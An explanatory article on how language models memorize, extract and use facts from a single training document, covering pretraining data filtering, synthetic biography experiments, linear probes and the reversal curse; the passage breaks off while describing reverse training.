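# Memorized text and usable knowledge: what a language model gains from a single document

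## Storing a text, answering from it and acting on it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. They later fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Because a model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, some developers run a hazard filter, a program that removes documents or passages judged dangerous from the pretraining data.

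In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology text. A keyword list flags suspicious documents, and a small classifier then selects which of those to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. They set the filter to remove too much rather than too little, but filters make errors, and a training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents. If one dangerous document gets through, what does the model gain from it?

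A language model might learn from a document how to recite it, answer questions about it, or help somebody do what it describes, and it can have one of these abilities without the others. For information with both harmless and harmful uses, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for controlling the capability a user can actually reach, rather than whatever underlies it. Most experiments on how models learn facts measure reciting and answering, which are much easier to test than helping.

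### Weights and context

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable in that position. Then it moves on to other text. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes training a model with about a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens in this way. The model retains a document only through these small changes to its weights, not as a stored file.

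A model can also draw on text in context, meaning text supplied in the prompt, without any change to its weights. A leaked training document, by contrast, affects the model through its weights. The difference matters because models handle the same facts very differently in the two places. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities and tested whether it could get from a description to a name when it had seen them only in the other order. It scored close to the maximum with all the sentences in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on them. (The gap was smaller on their other datasets.) So a model that works well from a pasted document may do badly on the same document after training on it. Similarly, the filtered models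 that O'Brien and colleagues trained lacked many biology facts in their weights, yet answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

A model that can recite a sentence from its weights may still be unable to use the fact in it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives the example of a model that correctly completes a sentence about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace but cannot answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Pretraining rewards predicting the right token after a particular run of earlier tokens, so a model can succeed by relying on those exact words, and a question uses different words. In the paper's experiments with invented biographies, the model was tested on people it had seen no questions about in training. Its accuracy was 9.7% when it had trained on one version of each biography and 96.6% when it had trained on five varied versions.

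### Five tests and a bread slicer

A developer trains a model on a repair manual for a fictional bread slicer, the Tarrow 6, and wants to find out what the model got from it. The manual states that when the amber lamp blinks twice, the drive belt has slipped. Elsewhere it states that the belt is behind the rear panel, and that the owner must unplug the machine before taking the panel off. It then explains how to refit the belt.

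| Test | What success looks like |
|---|---|
| Continue the text | Given the opening words of the sentence about the amber lamp, the model adds that the drive belt has slipped. |
| Answer a reworded question | Asked what is wrong with a Tarrow 6 whose yellow light keeps flashing in pairs, the model names the belt. |
| Answer in reverse | Asked how a Tarrow 6 signals a slipped belt, the model describes two amber blinks. |
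| Manipulate the fact | Asked whether two amber blinks call for a repair with the plug out, the model combines three separate statements and answers yes. |
| Complete a practical task | With the model's help, someone who has never opened a slicer gets a broken Tarrow 6 cutting bread again. |

Continuing the text correctly is called memorization, and answering the reworded question correctly is called extraction. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Manipulation is any further use of a stored fact, such as classifying it, comparing it or combining it with another. The table lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest, but a model can fail one and pass a later one.

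Researchers divide these levels of learning differently. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about invented subjects, including a government of Mars, and tested models on each passage at three levels: with a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that draws on several sentences. These tests correspond to continuing, rewording and manipulating. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two standards. A model "encodes" a fact if it can usually produce it in at least one setting that closely resembles the source text. It "knows" the fact only if it usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction and in different wordings. The share of facts a model has "learned" can therefore differ a good deal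 depending on the standard.

When they test for encoding, they also switch off thinking (or chain of thought), the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts or guess it well, and so pass the test without having stored it.

The practical task differs in kind from the others because much of what it requires is not in the manual. On a real slicer, the lamp might be dead, the belt might be torn instead of slipped, or the owner might describe the wrong part. The helper has to notice this, choose what to check next and recognize when a step has failed. Operational capability is the ability to carry a real task through to a working result, or to help a person do so. O'Brien and colleagues state that their main benchmark does not measure it directly. The benchmark's questions cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless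 knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. The researchers note that real biological risk may also depend on skills such as interpreting images and using tools.

Knowing a procedure differs somewhat from knowing facts. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which a model had to apply an invented rule, loosely modelled on taking a derivative, to new expressions. Supplying examples in the prompt again beat fine-tuning, most clearly when there were few examples. But the experiment needed its own evaluation methods, and different factors seemed to drive the results, so findings about celebrity names should be applied to repair instructions with some caution.

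### One document, one wording, one exposure

The number of documents a model is trained on is separate from the number of exposures to each one. An exposure is one use of a given text in a training step, and a developer can expose a model to the same page once or a thousand times. If the Tarrow manual sits on a single web page, it is one document. If the maker also publishes a quick guide that states the same facts in other sentences, the facts exist in two wordings.

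In the basic setting of their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote one biography per person, in one wording, and trained the models on the whole set between 540 and 1,350 times, depending on the model. Too little repetition therefore cannot explain why the models failed to answer questions afterwards. The experiments also do not measure the effect of a single pass.

To separate the effects of exposure and wording, Chang and colleagues inserted some passages into pretraining once, some ten times unchanged, and some ten times with a new paraphrase each time. Comparing one copy with ten unchanged copies isolates the effect of exposure because the wording is the same, while comparing ten unchanged copies with ten paraphrases isolates the effect of wording because the number of exposures is the same.

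The Kimi Team ran a similar comparison on an early version of their model, using encyclopedia text and SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Every arm had ten exposures:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 each | 28.94% |

The table supports its usual reading, that varied wording beats repetition. But a single rewrite repeated ten times, with no variation, produced more than two thirds of the improvement. Something about the rewritten text itself, perhaps its style, seems to have helped. The model had also already been through a good deal of pretraining, so none of these figures reflects training from scratch.

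In the simplest leak, a model sees one document once, in one wording, but real training data is messier. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that near-duplicates are very common in standard text collections. A filter that misses a page may also miss copies of it. Applying an experimental result to a leak therefore requires knowing how many exposures and wordings the experiment used.

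### Why the format of a test changes the score

A tester can check a single fact, such as that two amber blinks mean a slipped belt, in several ways. A multiple-choice test lists four faults, and the model answers with a letter. A free-answer test gives only the question. A cloze test gives an unfinished statement for the model to complete, without listing any options. In practice, many cloze tests are scored by likelihood. The tester keeps a list of possible endings out of the prompt, has the model assign a probability to each, and counts the most probable as its answer.

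The same model can do well on one question format and badly on another. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks, using both lettered options and cloze form. On MMLU, which contains exam questions from 57 subjects, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% in cloze form. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in cloze form. The researchers' explanation is that many exam questions make sense only when the options are in view ("which of the following"), while continuing a scene is close to what models are trained to do in pretraining.

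Multiple-choice options leak information about the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among MMLU's options without showing it the question. It got 39% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. On the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, which also has four options per question, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they made a cloze version. Even well-built options test whether a model can recognize the answer, not whether it can produce it. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but no more trouble recognizing them in a list.

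Cloze tests can err the other way. They measure the probability of particular words, so "the belt has slipped" and "the belt has come off its wheel" may get different scores even though either answer would be good enough for the slicer's owner. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that under likelihood scoring in general, a gap between two models can reflect the phrasing each one trained on, with no difference in knowledge. Free answers avoid both problems but need a grader who can tell when two phrasings mean the same thing.

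A model can also fail a multiple-choice question that it answers correctly in its own words. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, compared the two formats item by item. In 19% of cases a model was right only in multiple choice, and in 6% only in its free answer. About 39% of the free answers were partly right and were not counted. On one item, all five models gave the right answer freely, but four of them then chose a more dramatic option from the list. These questions are about audio rather than stored facts, but they show that the format alone can keep a model from giving an answer it is able to produce.

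### What the document adds

A model that has trained on the Tarrow manual and answers 70% of the questions about it may not have learned all those answers from the manual. Owners may have discussed the double blink on many forums, and anyone who knows about belts could guess some of the other answers. A document's marginal contribution is what the model can do after training on it minus what it could do without it. If an otherwise identical model that never saw the manual answers 60% of the questions, the manual's marginal contribution is 10 percentage points.

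Zhang and colleagues gave this a precise form for memorization. For a document x, and a measure M of how well a model predicts x, they define

mem(x) = average M over models trained with x − average M over models trained without x

Their M is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. A document's score is the average M of models trained on it minus the average M of models that were not. To estimate these averages, they trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and 300 had not. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65, a difference of 65 percentage points. Stock-market notices that appeared in many near-identical copies scored about 0.04, because a model that missed one notice had learned the pattern from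 the others. A low score can also mean that a document was so hard to learn that even models trained on it predicted it poorly.

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, calls models trained without the document the "cleanest reference", because everything the rest of the data teaches cancels out. It also notes that a single pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, which matters for large models because nobody is going to pay for 400 pretraining runs. The definition of Zhang and colleagues covers only the lowest level, reciting the text, and their models went over the data 60 times. But the same subtraction works with other measures. If M is accuracy on reworded questions, or the share of people who get their slicer working, the difference is the document's contribution at that level.

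The risk of misuse can also be measured against what a person could do without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of models with freely downloadable weights as the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. A document might raise a model's score substantially but add little risk if the people who would misuse it can find the same text themselves. O'Brien and colleagues likewise expect models with search tools to offer limited uplift, because a person could use the tools directly. This argument is strong when the obstacle is finding the text, but weaker when a person has the text and cannot follow it, as can happen with a repair manual.

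## One biography per person: the synthetic biography experiments

A model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography, or it may have trained on that exact question and its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that removing such questions from web data would not rule out the second possibility, because a version in French or broken English could survive. They instead invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger. No text about her exists outside the experiment, so a model that never trained on her biography can only guess who employed her.

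### Inventing 100,000 people

A program generated 100,000 people with unique full names and gave each one a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a work city. It drew the first five at random and independently, from lists that included 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so a person's birth city doesn't help predict what they studied. The work city is the city where the employer has its headquarters. Because 13.7% of the companies are based in New York, a model that always answers "New York" gets about that share of the work cities right.

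The program then generated a six-sentence biography for each person, with one sentence per attribute, each drawn from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person has a single biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first one. Forger's biography gives, in order, her birth date (October 2, 1996), birth city (Princeton, New Jersey), university (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and work city (Menlo Park, California).

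The main model had 124 million weights and a design close to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It started from random weights and trained only on the biographies, so its training text contained no questions. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same questions about the other 50,000. Fine-tuning showed the model what the questions looked like and what sort of answer to give, but the answers for the test half appeared only in the biographies. Only exact matches counted as correct, not synonyms or partial answers.

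They also ran the main experiments on more natural text. Here Llama, Meta's language model, wrote the biographies from the same attributes and embroidered them freely. (Forger became a "renowned social media strategist" who loves traveling.)

### Over 99% on the text, 9.7% on the questions

After 540 passes over the biographies, the model predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. It was then fine-tuned on questions about half of the people and learned to answer those almost perfectly, but it scored only 9.7% on the same questions about the other half.

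The paper's abstract gives this figure as 0%. The difference comes mostly from birth dates, which always directly follow the name. The model got 33% of those questions right. The 9.7% is an average over six attributes, and a model that got 33% on birth dates, answered "New York" to every work-city question and failed everything else would average 7.8%. So 0% is roughly right for facts further from the name.

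A bigger model and more repetition did not help. A model with 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 for every person in the data, still failed after 1,350 passes. Forgetting does not explain the failure well either. Heavy fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, but Allen-Zhu and Li also used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additions, and accuracy rose only slightly. The biographies were still in the weights, but no fine-tuning setting they tried let the model use those facts to answer questions.

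### Five wordings and five orders

Knowledge augmentation means giving the same facts in several wordings or sentence orders. In a second version of Forger's biography, she "came into this world" on October 2, 1996, and "originated from" Princeton. In a reordered version, the sentence about Menlo Park might come third. Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the pretraining data and kept the model and the training settings the same:

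| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on questions about the test half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| With a French translation added | about 40% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model saw each of the five versions of a biography about 108 times, compared with 540 times when there was only one version. The variety helped despite this reduction.

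Reordering the sentences alone improved recall more than rewording them alone. *Facts in Stats* (2025), a later study with synthetic data, takes the finding to show that recall after fine-tuning is possible only if a fact appears in several templates. That summary is too narrow, since the same six sentences in five different orders were enough for 70% accuracy.

The single shuffle is the odd result in the table because it made things worse. The 33% came from the standard order, which puts every birth date next to the person's name. When each biography has its own random order, only about one in six birth dates is next to the name, and with one biography per person the model never sees the same facts in a different order.

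These changes restate the same facts about Forger without adding any, so they are milder than auxiliary views, which are texts that explain the same content in another form.

### Where the model keeps the employer

To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the point in a biography at which the model already has a later fact available internally. They froze the pretrained model, fed it Forger's biography and stopped at six places, each just before one of the attributes. At each place they took the model's last hidden state, a list of 768 numbers from which it predicts the next token. They then trained a simple classifier to identify her employer from those numbers alone. For a hidden state h, the classifier gives each possible employer e a score

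score(e) = w_e · h + b_e

and picks the highest. The weights w_e and the constant b_e are all it learns, apart from a very small adjustment to how the model takes in words. Such a classifier is called a linear probe. It can do little more than weigh the numbers and add them up, so if it finds the employer, the model must have stored the employer in an easily readable form.

With one biography per person, the probe found the employer about 2% of the time at the earlier places, hardly better than guessing. Just before the word "Meta", its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had therefore tied Meta to the text leading up to it, including details such as her birthday and university, rather than to Forger herself. That was enough for pretraining, where the same text always came before her employer, but a question contains only her name.

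With five shuffled wordings, the probe was right almost every time at the first of the six places, where the model has read little more than the name. When both the wording and the order vary, the name is the only clue that comes before the employer in every version.

The milder augmentations fall in between. The probe could read the employer at the first place for 21% of people after a single shuffle of the sentences, and for 97% when each biography appeared in five different orders. Using the full name in every sentence instead of "she" had a similar effect, since it puts the name close to each fact. With five wordings in the standard order, repeating the name raised the probe's accuracy at the first place from 5.5% to 98.1%.

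Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the model only a person's name and probed the hidden state after it for facts about that person. Across the training sets, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer with the facts if they were readable from that hidden state, but not otherwise.

However, the variation must also change the order of related facts. In another dataset, the employer always came before the work city, the university before the major and the birth date before the birth city, while the three pairs appeared in random order. The probe then recovered the second fact in a pair much better after the first had appeared in the text. More versions of each biography weakened this dependence but did not remove it. The same dependence probably explains why work cities were the weakest attribute in the main experiments, since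 the model can infer Menlo Park from Meta without linking the city directly to Forger.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether reading from left to right causes these failures. They trained a model in the style of BERT, which fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, even with varied biographies. Their explanation is that a blanked-out word is easiest to recover from the word most closely associated with it, so the model learns to get "Bellevue" from "WA" and only weakly links either one to the person.

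The probes show that readable storage and correct answers go together in small models trained only on biographies. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for a similar link in eleven ordinary pretrained models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took information a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal. They then fine-tuned the model to match some of the places with their animals, without stating that the animals stood for continents. They tested whether a model trained to match Paris with the crab would also match Munich with it.

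The model's success on new places depended on how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model before fine-tuning. Across 70 such relations, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and success on new places was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the places or people were in pretraining text. Learning something new on top of a known fact differs from answering a question about that fact. But the result suggests that in real models, too, recall of a fact is a poor guide to whether the model can use it for anything else.

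### Help from text about other people

The model also answered well when the questions came earlier, during pretraining. In this mixed training, Allen-Zhu and Li included everyone's biographies and the questions about half of the people. With one biography per person, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, or 77.7% when Llama had written the biographies.

They compare the way the model learned to a student who studies past exam papers. The model first learned the answers to its training questions, which helped it predict the biographies of the same people. It caught up on the biographies of the other half of the people only after a long delay, and its answers about them improved last. Questions made up about four fifths of the training text. For comparison, they note that Llama drew 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer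 sites.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 invented people and three pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion weights. Mixed training beat training on biographies first and questions afterwards by more than 38 points, although the models stored the biographies successfully under both methods. The researchers compared a model's internal state just before a fact in the biography with its state when asked about that fact. For a person's occupation, the two states were similar enough for reliable recall in 76% of cases after mixed training, but in only 20% after two-stage training.

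Adding varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Famous people have many biographies online, while most people have one at best. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies in different wordings, to the original 100,000 people with one shuffled biography each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the ordinary people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Facts about the ordinary people also became much easier to recover from their names using probes.

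This is the most important result for a single leaked document, because it shows that texts about other subjects can make a text with only one wording usable. But when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with a large body of text from Wikipedia and books, the model still could not answer questions about the ordinary people. The benefit also shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in form, for instance when only the celebrities' sentences came in varied orders. How much a real document benefits would then depend on how much similar text is in the training data.

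Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, isolate one part of this effect. They trained two copies of a pretrained model with 410 million weights on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy saw only plain statements, while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and short entries. Both copies then trained identically on plain statements of a new set of capitals. When tested on the new capitals in the form of a list entry, which neither had seen, the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%.

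The earlier facts did not have to be true. When the short entries in the earlier training gave every country the wrong capital, the model still scored 64% on the new entries, and after earlier training on currencies it scored 90%. The model carried over a way of responding to a type of request. This carried over poorly to two forms that shared little wording with the earlier training, on which the better copy scored only 17% and 23%.

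The failing copy had also learned the new capitals. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that a plain statement produces, accuracy on the list entries rose from zero to 96%. Training on the new facts for four times as long left accuracy at zero. So a model can fail to retrieve a memorized fact for at least two reasons. One model had tied Forger's employer to the wrong part of her biography. The other had stored the capitals in a usable way but didn't recall them because of how the request was worded.

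### Can later fine-tuning rescue a memorized fact?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from their failed attempts that a model that has memorized text word by word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge" from it. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, report that it can be. They trained models to memorize pairs of names joined by a new, meaningless marker. For example, "Gene Finley", the marker and "Cody Ross" stood for the fact that Cody Ross is Finley's mother, but nothing in the training text indicated this. After 20 passes, the model answered ordinary questions about such pairs correctly 36% of the time. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the pairs, using a single wording for each kind of fact. Accuracy on the other half reached 76%.

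Fine-tuning worked better when the model had memorized the pairs more thoroughly. For facts about who wrote a book, accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning was 35% if the model had made 3 passes over the pairs and 98% if it had made 10. After 20 passes, fine-tuning on a single pair gave 76% accuracy.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Wu and colleagues |
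|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Random weights | Eight pretrained models, 1 to 14 billion weights |
| Facts | Six for each of 100,000 people | 100 of each of five kinds |
| Text to memorize | A six-sentence biography | Two names with a marker between them |
| Correct answer | Exact match | The right name appears somewhere in the output |
| Accuracy on facts kept out of fine-tuning | 9.7% | 76% |

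The starting model matters. A pretrained model has seen millions of questions and many ways of saying that someone is someone's mother, while the model that memorized Forger's biography had seen neither. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, tested this difference with RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, and an identical model without pretraining. Both memorized 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and as many about places of death. When the statement was rephrased as a question, the pretrained model got 32% right. After fine-tuning on 5 to 500 examples, depending on how far the new wording was from the old, it reached 90% even on difficult wordings. The model without pretraining got only 1% to 4% right on the least similar wordings, even after 500 examples.

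But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the models Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues used were also pretrained and still did far worse when the questions came after the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention that another group confirmed their findings on a pretrained 7-billion-weight Llama model.

The memorized text in the rote-learning experiment was much easier to work with. The answer comes right after the name and the marker, with no birthday or university in between for the model to rely on. The marker also always labels the kind of fact in the same way, which is essential. When Wu and colleagues left it out and had the model memorize bare pairs of names, fine-tuning brought no improvement on new wordings. When they replaced the marker with an ordinary sentence and then fine-tuned on a different sentence, accuracy on further wordings fell.

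So "never" is too strong. Fine-tuning can make memorized facts usable, at least when the model has had broad pretraining and the facts are stored as short, consistently labelled pairs. Real documents are rarely written that way. A sentence deep in a manual that refers to its subject as "it" is more like the fifth sentence of Forger's biography.

### How far the biographies resemble real text

The biographies are artificial in ways that can make the model's task harder or easier than it would be with real documents. Their facts are arbitrary, so background knowledge doesn't help. Studying at Princeton, for example, doesn't make a job at Meta more likely. The facts in a real document are usually related, so a model can sometimes guess one it has stored badly. But the training data is also unusually clean and repetitive. Every biography covers the same six attributes, which may make it easy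 to learn a general pattern from the celebrities and apply it to everyone else. Biographies of real people cover different things in different detail, and some disagree with each other.

Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from follow-up work with a billion weights and 20 million people, which makes the small scale of the experiments less of a concern. That model is still tiny next to current ones, and its training data still consists of biographies. The later Hubble models are larger and were pretrained on ordinary text with paraphrased biographies added. The six questions also ask only for facts as stated in the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li study how models classify and compare such facts in a companion paper.

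The number of exposures is a harder problem, since a model may see a leaked document only once. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) uses the same kind of biographies to study exposure. Its invented people appear once, twice and so on up to 256 times, in some runs as separate documents scattered through real web text. The models have about 100 million weights or fewer, and the sentences in each biography are in random order. To test recall, the study gives the model a training sentence that stops just before the fact. The model in the original experiment passed this kind of test more than 99% of the time.

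## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

In the biography experiments, every question about Anya Briar Forger gave her name and asked for a fact, the same order as in her biography. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models usually fail when a question gives the fact and asks for the name. For example, a model that has learned from a sentence that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to answer when asked who the first woman in space was.

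### Thirty facts in thirty wordings

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions to go with them. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". For 30 of these facts, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, every sentence put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on these sentences and then asked about each fact in new wordings:

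| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because only exact matches counted, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

In reverse, training did not even make the correct name detectably more likely. The researchers gave the model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, and in 11 of them the correct name scored slightly lower on average.

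The 30 paraphrases helped the model handle new wordings in the trained direction, but did not help in the reverse direction. A GPT-3 model with 350 million weights also scored 0.0% in reverse in a larger run with 100 facts in 100 paraphrases each. The training data included 30 other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, but this did not help either. Varied wording is therefore not enough if every version mentions the two things in the same order.

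As in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the failure disappeared when the fact was in context. With the statement and three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly.

Many real documents will be less one-sided than these training sentences. Berglund and colleagues note that both orders often appear in the same text, because a writer who introduces Tereshkova as the first woman in space may later begin a sentence with "As the first woman in space".

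### Celebrities' parents and reversed instructions

The second experiment used real people and no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for a child of each parent, and GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

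The gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The researchers also asked each reverse question ten times, since the model might name a sibling, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once.

This test of the curse is less direct because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 had trained on. They suspect that its training data mentioned parents mostly in text about their famous children. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid giving out information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were still harder for more recent models.

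In the third experiment, the models learned instructions for answering questions. One set put the question first, for instance telling the model to answer a question about its favorite childhood book with *Charlotte's Web*. The other set put the answer first, as in "Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see this question". Each set had 1,100 instructions, and for 1,000 of them the training data also showed the question with its answer. The test used the remaining 100 questions. Llama-1 models with 7 to 30 billion weights scored above 80% if the instructions had put the question first, and below 7% if they had put the answer first. The researchers attribute the few correct answers in the answer-first set to chance.

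### Inverse search in models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li found the curse independently, within days of these fine-tuning results, in models that started from random weights and learned the invented biographies. Their finding makes it less likely that the curse is a side effect of fine-tuning on sets that are tiny compared with a pretraining run. They call recall in the reverse direction "inverse search".

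The easiest version gave models all six facts about a person and asked only for the person's first name. After training on such questions about half of the people, they got almost none right about the other half. Mixed training, which had worked well for ordinary questions, did not help. Neither did larger models, 50 times as many people, or five biographies per person with the sentences shuffled and the full name in every sentence.

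That last failure is surprising, because in those biographies Forger's name often comes straight after her employer's, at the start of the next sentence. But her name had already appeared at the top of the text, so the model could presumably copy it from there and never had to work it out from "Meta Platforms". Accuracy rose only when some of the facts came before the first mention of the name, as in biographies that end "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". Allen-Zhu and Li point out that asking for the name is then no longer a reversed question.

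Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, a text that people nearly always write in one order, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It did better at recalling the preceding verse of the Bible when it could reason in writing. It wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online have verse numbers both before and after the verses. Written reasoning can thus sometimes make up for a missing reverse link through a series of forward steps, if the training text supplies a suitable intermediate fact, such as a verse number.

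Evidence also comes from ordinary pretraining. Grosse and colleagues, cited by Berglund and colleagues, estimated how much individual training examples influence the predictions of models with up to 52 billion weights. Examples in which A came before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than examples in which B came first.

### Why the other direction stays weak

The probability of a text that mentions both A and B can be broken down in two ways:

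P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

A model that reads from left to right and always meets A before B is trained only to predict B from A. Each training step makes B more probable after A. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that this objective does not ensure a good estimate of the probability of A given B. The two conditional probabilities are linked in any consistent set of probabilities, but a neural network computes them from different inputs, so training can improve one without changing the other.

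Berglund and colleagues describe the training step as myopic. A step on "A is B" depends only on how well the model predicts the text in front of it, not on whether storing something about A along with B would help with a later question that starts from B. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model with a single layer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as follows: the probability of B given A approaches one during training, while the probability of A given B never rises above that of a random guess.

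*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to word order rather than to a failure to understand that "husband of" and "wife of" are inverses. It uses controlled training data to separate the two explanations. Once the data included both orders, the models answered forward and reverse questions about equally well.

If the training objective causes the reversal curse, changing it should change the result. Lv and colleagues tested this with GLM, a family of models that can train either by ordinary next-token prediction or by blank-filling, in which the model restores a missing stretch of text and can use the words on both sides of it. They fine-tuned GLM on the invented celebrities, with the name always first, and then asked for names from descriptions. After next-token training, models with 2 and 10 billion weights both scored 0%. After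 blank-filling, they scored 88% and 74%. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama models to a similar objective and raised their reverse accuracy from 0% to about 70%.

This remedy worked in only one direction. For facts whose description came first in training, it made the correct description more probable when the prompt gave the name, but hardly improved the model's written answers. Lv and colleagues suspect that this is because too many true descriptions could follow "Joe Biden is", while only one name fits after "the American president is". The remedy also helped little beyond such one-line facts. On mathematics problems rewritten so that the solver has to work backwards from the answer, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.5%.

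### Reversed text and redundant statements

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. For example, a sentence that gives Cruise's name, then his birthday, then his mother's name also appears in a version that starts with his mother and ends with "Cruise". The model learns the reversed text as a kind of second language and can use what it learns there to answer questions in normal English.

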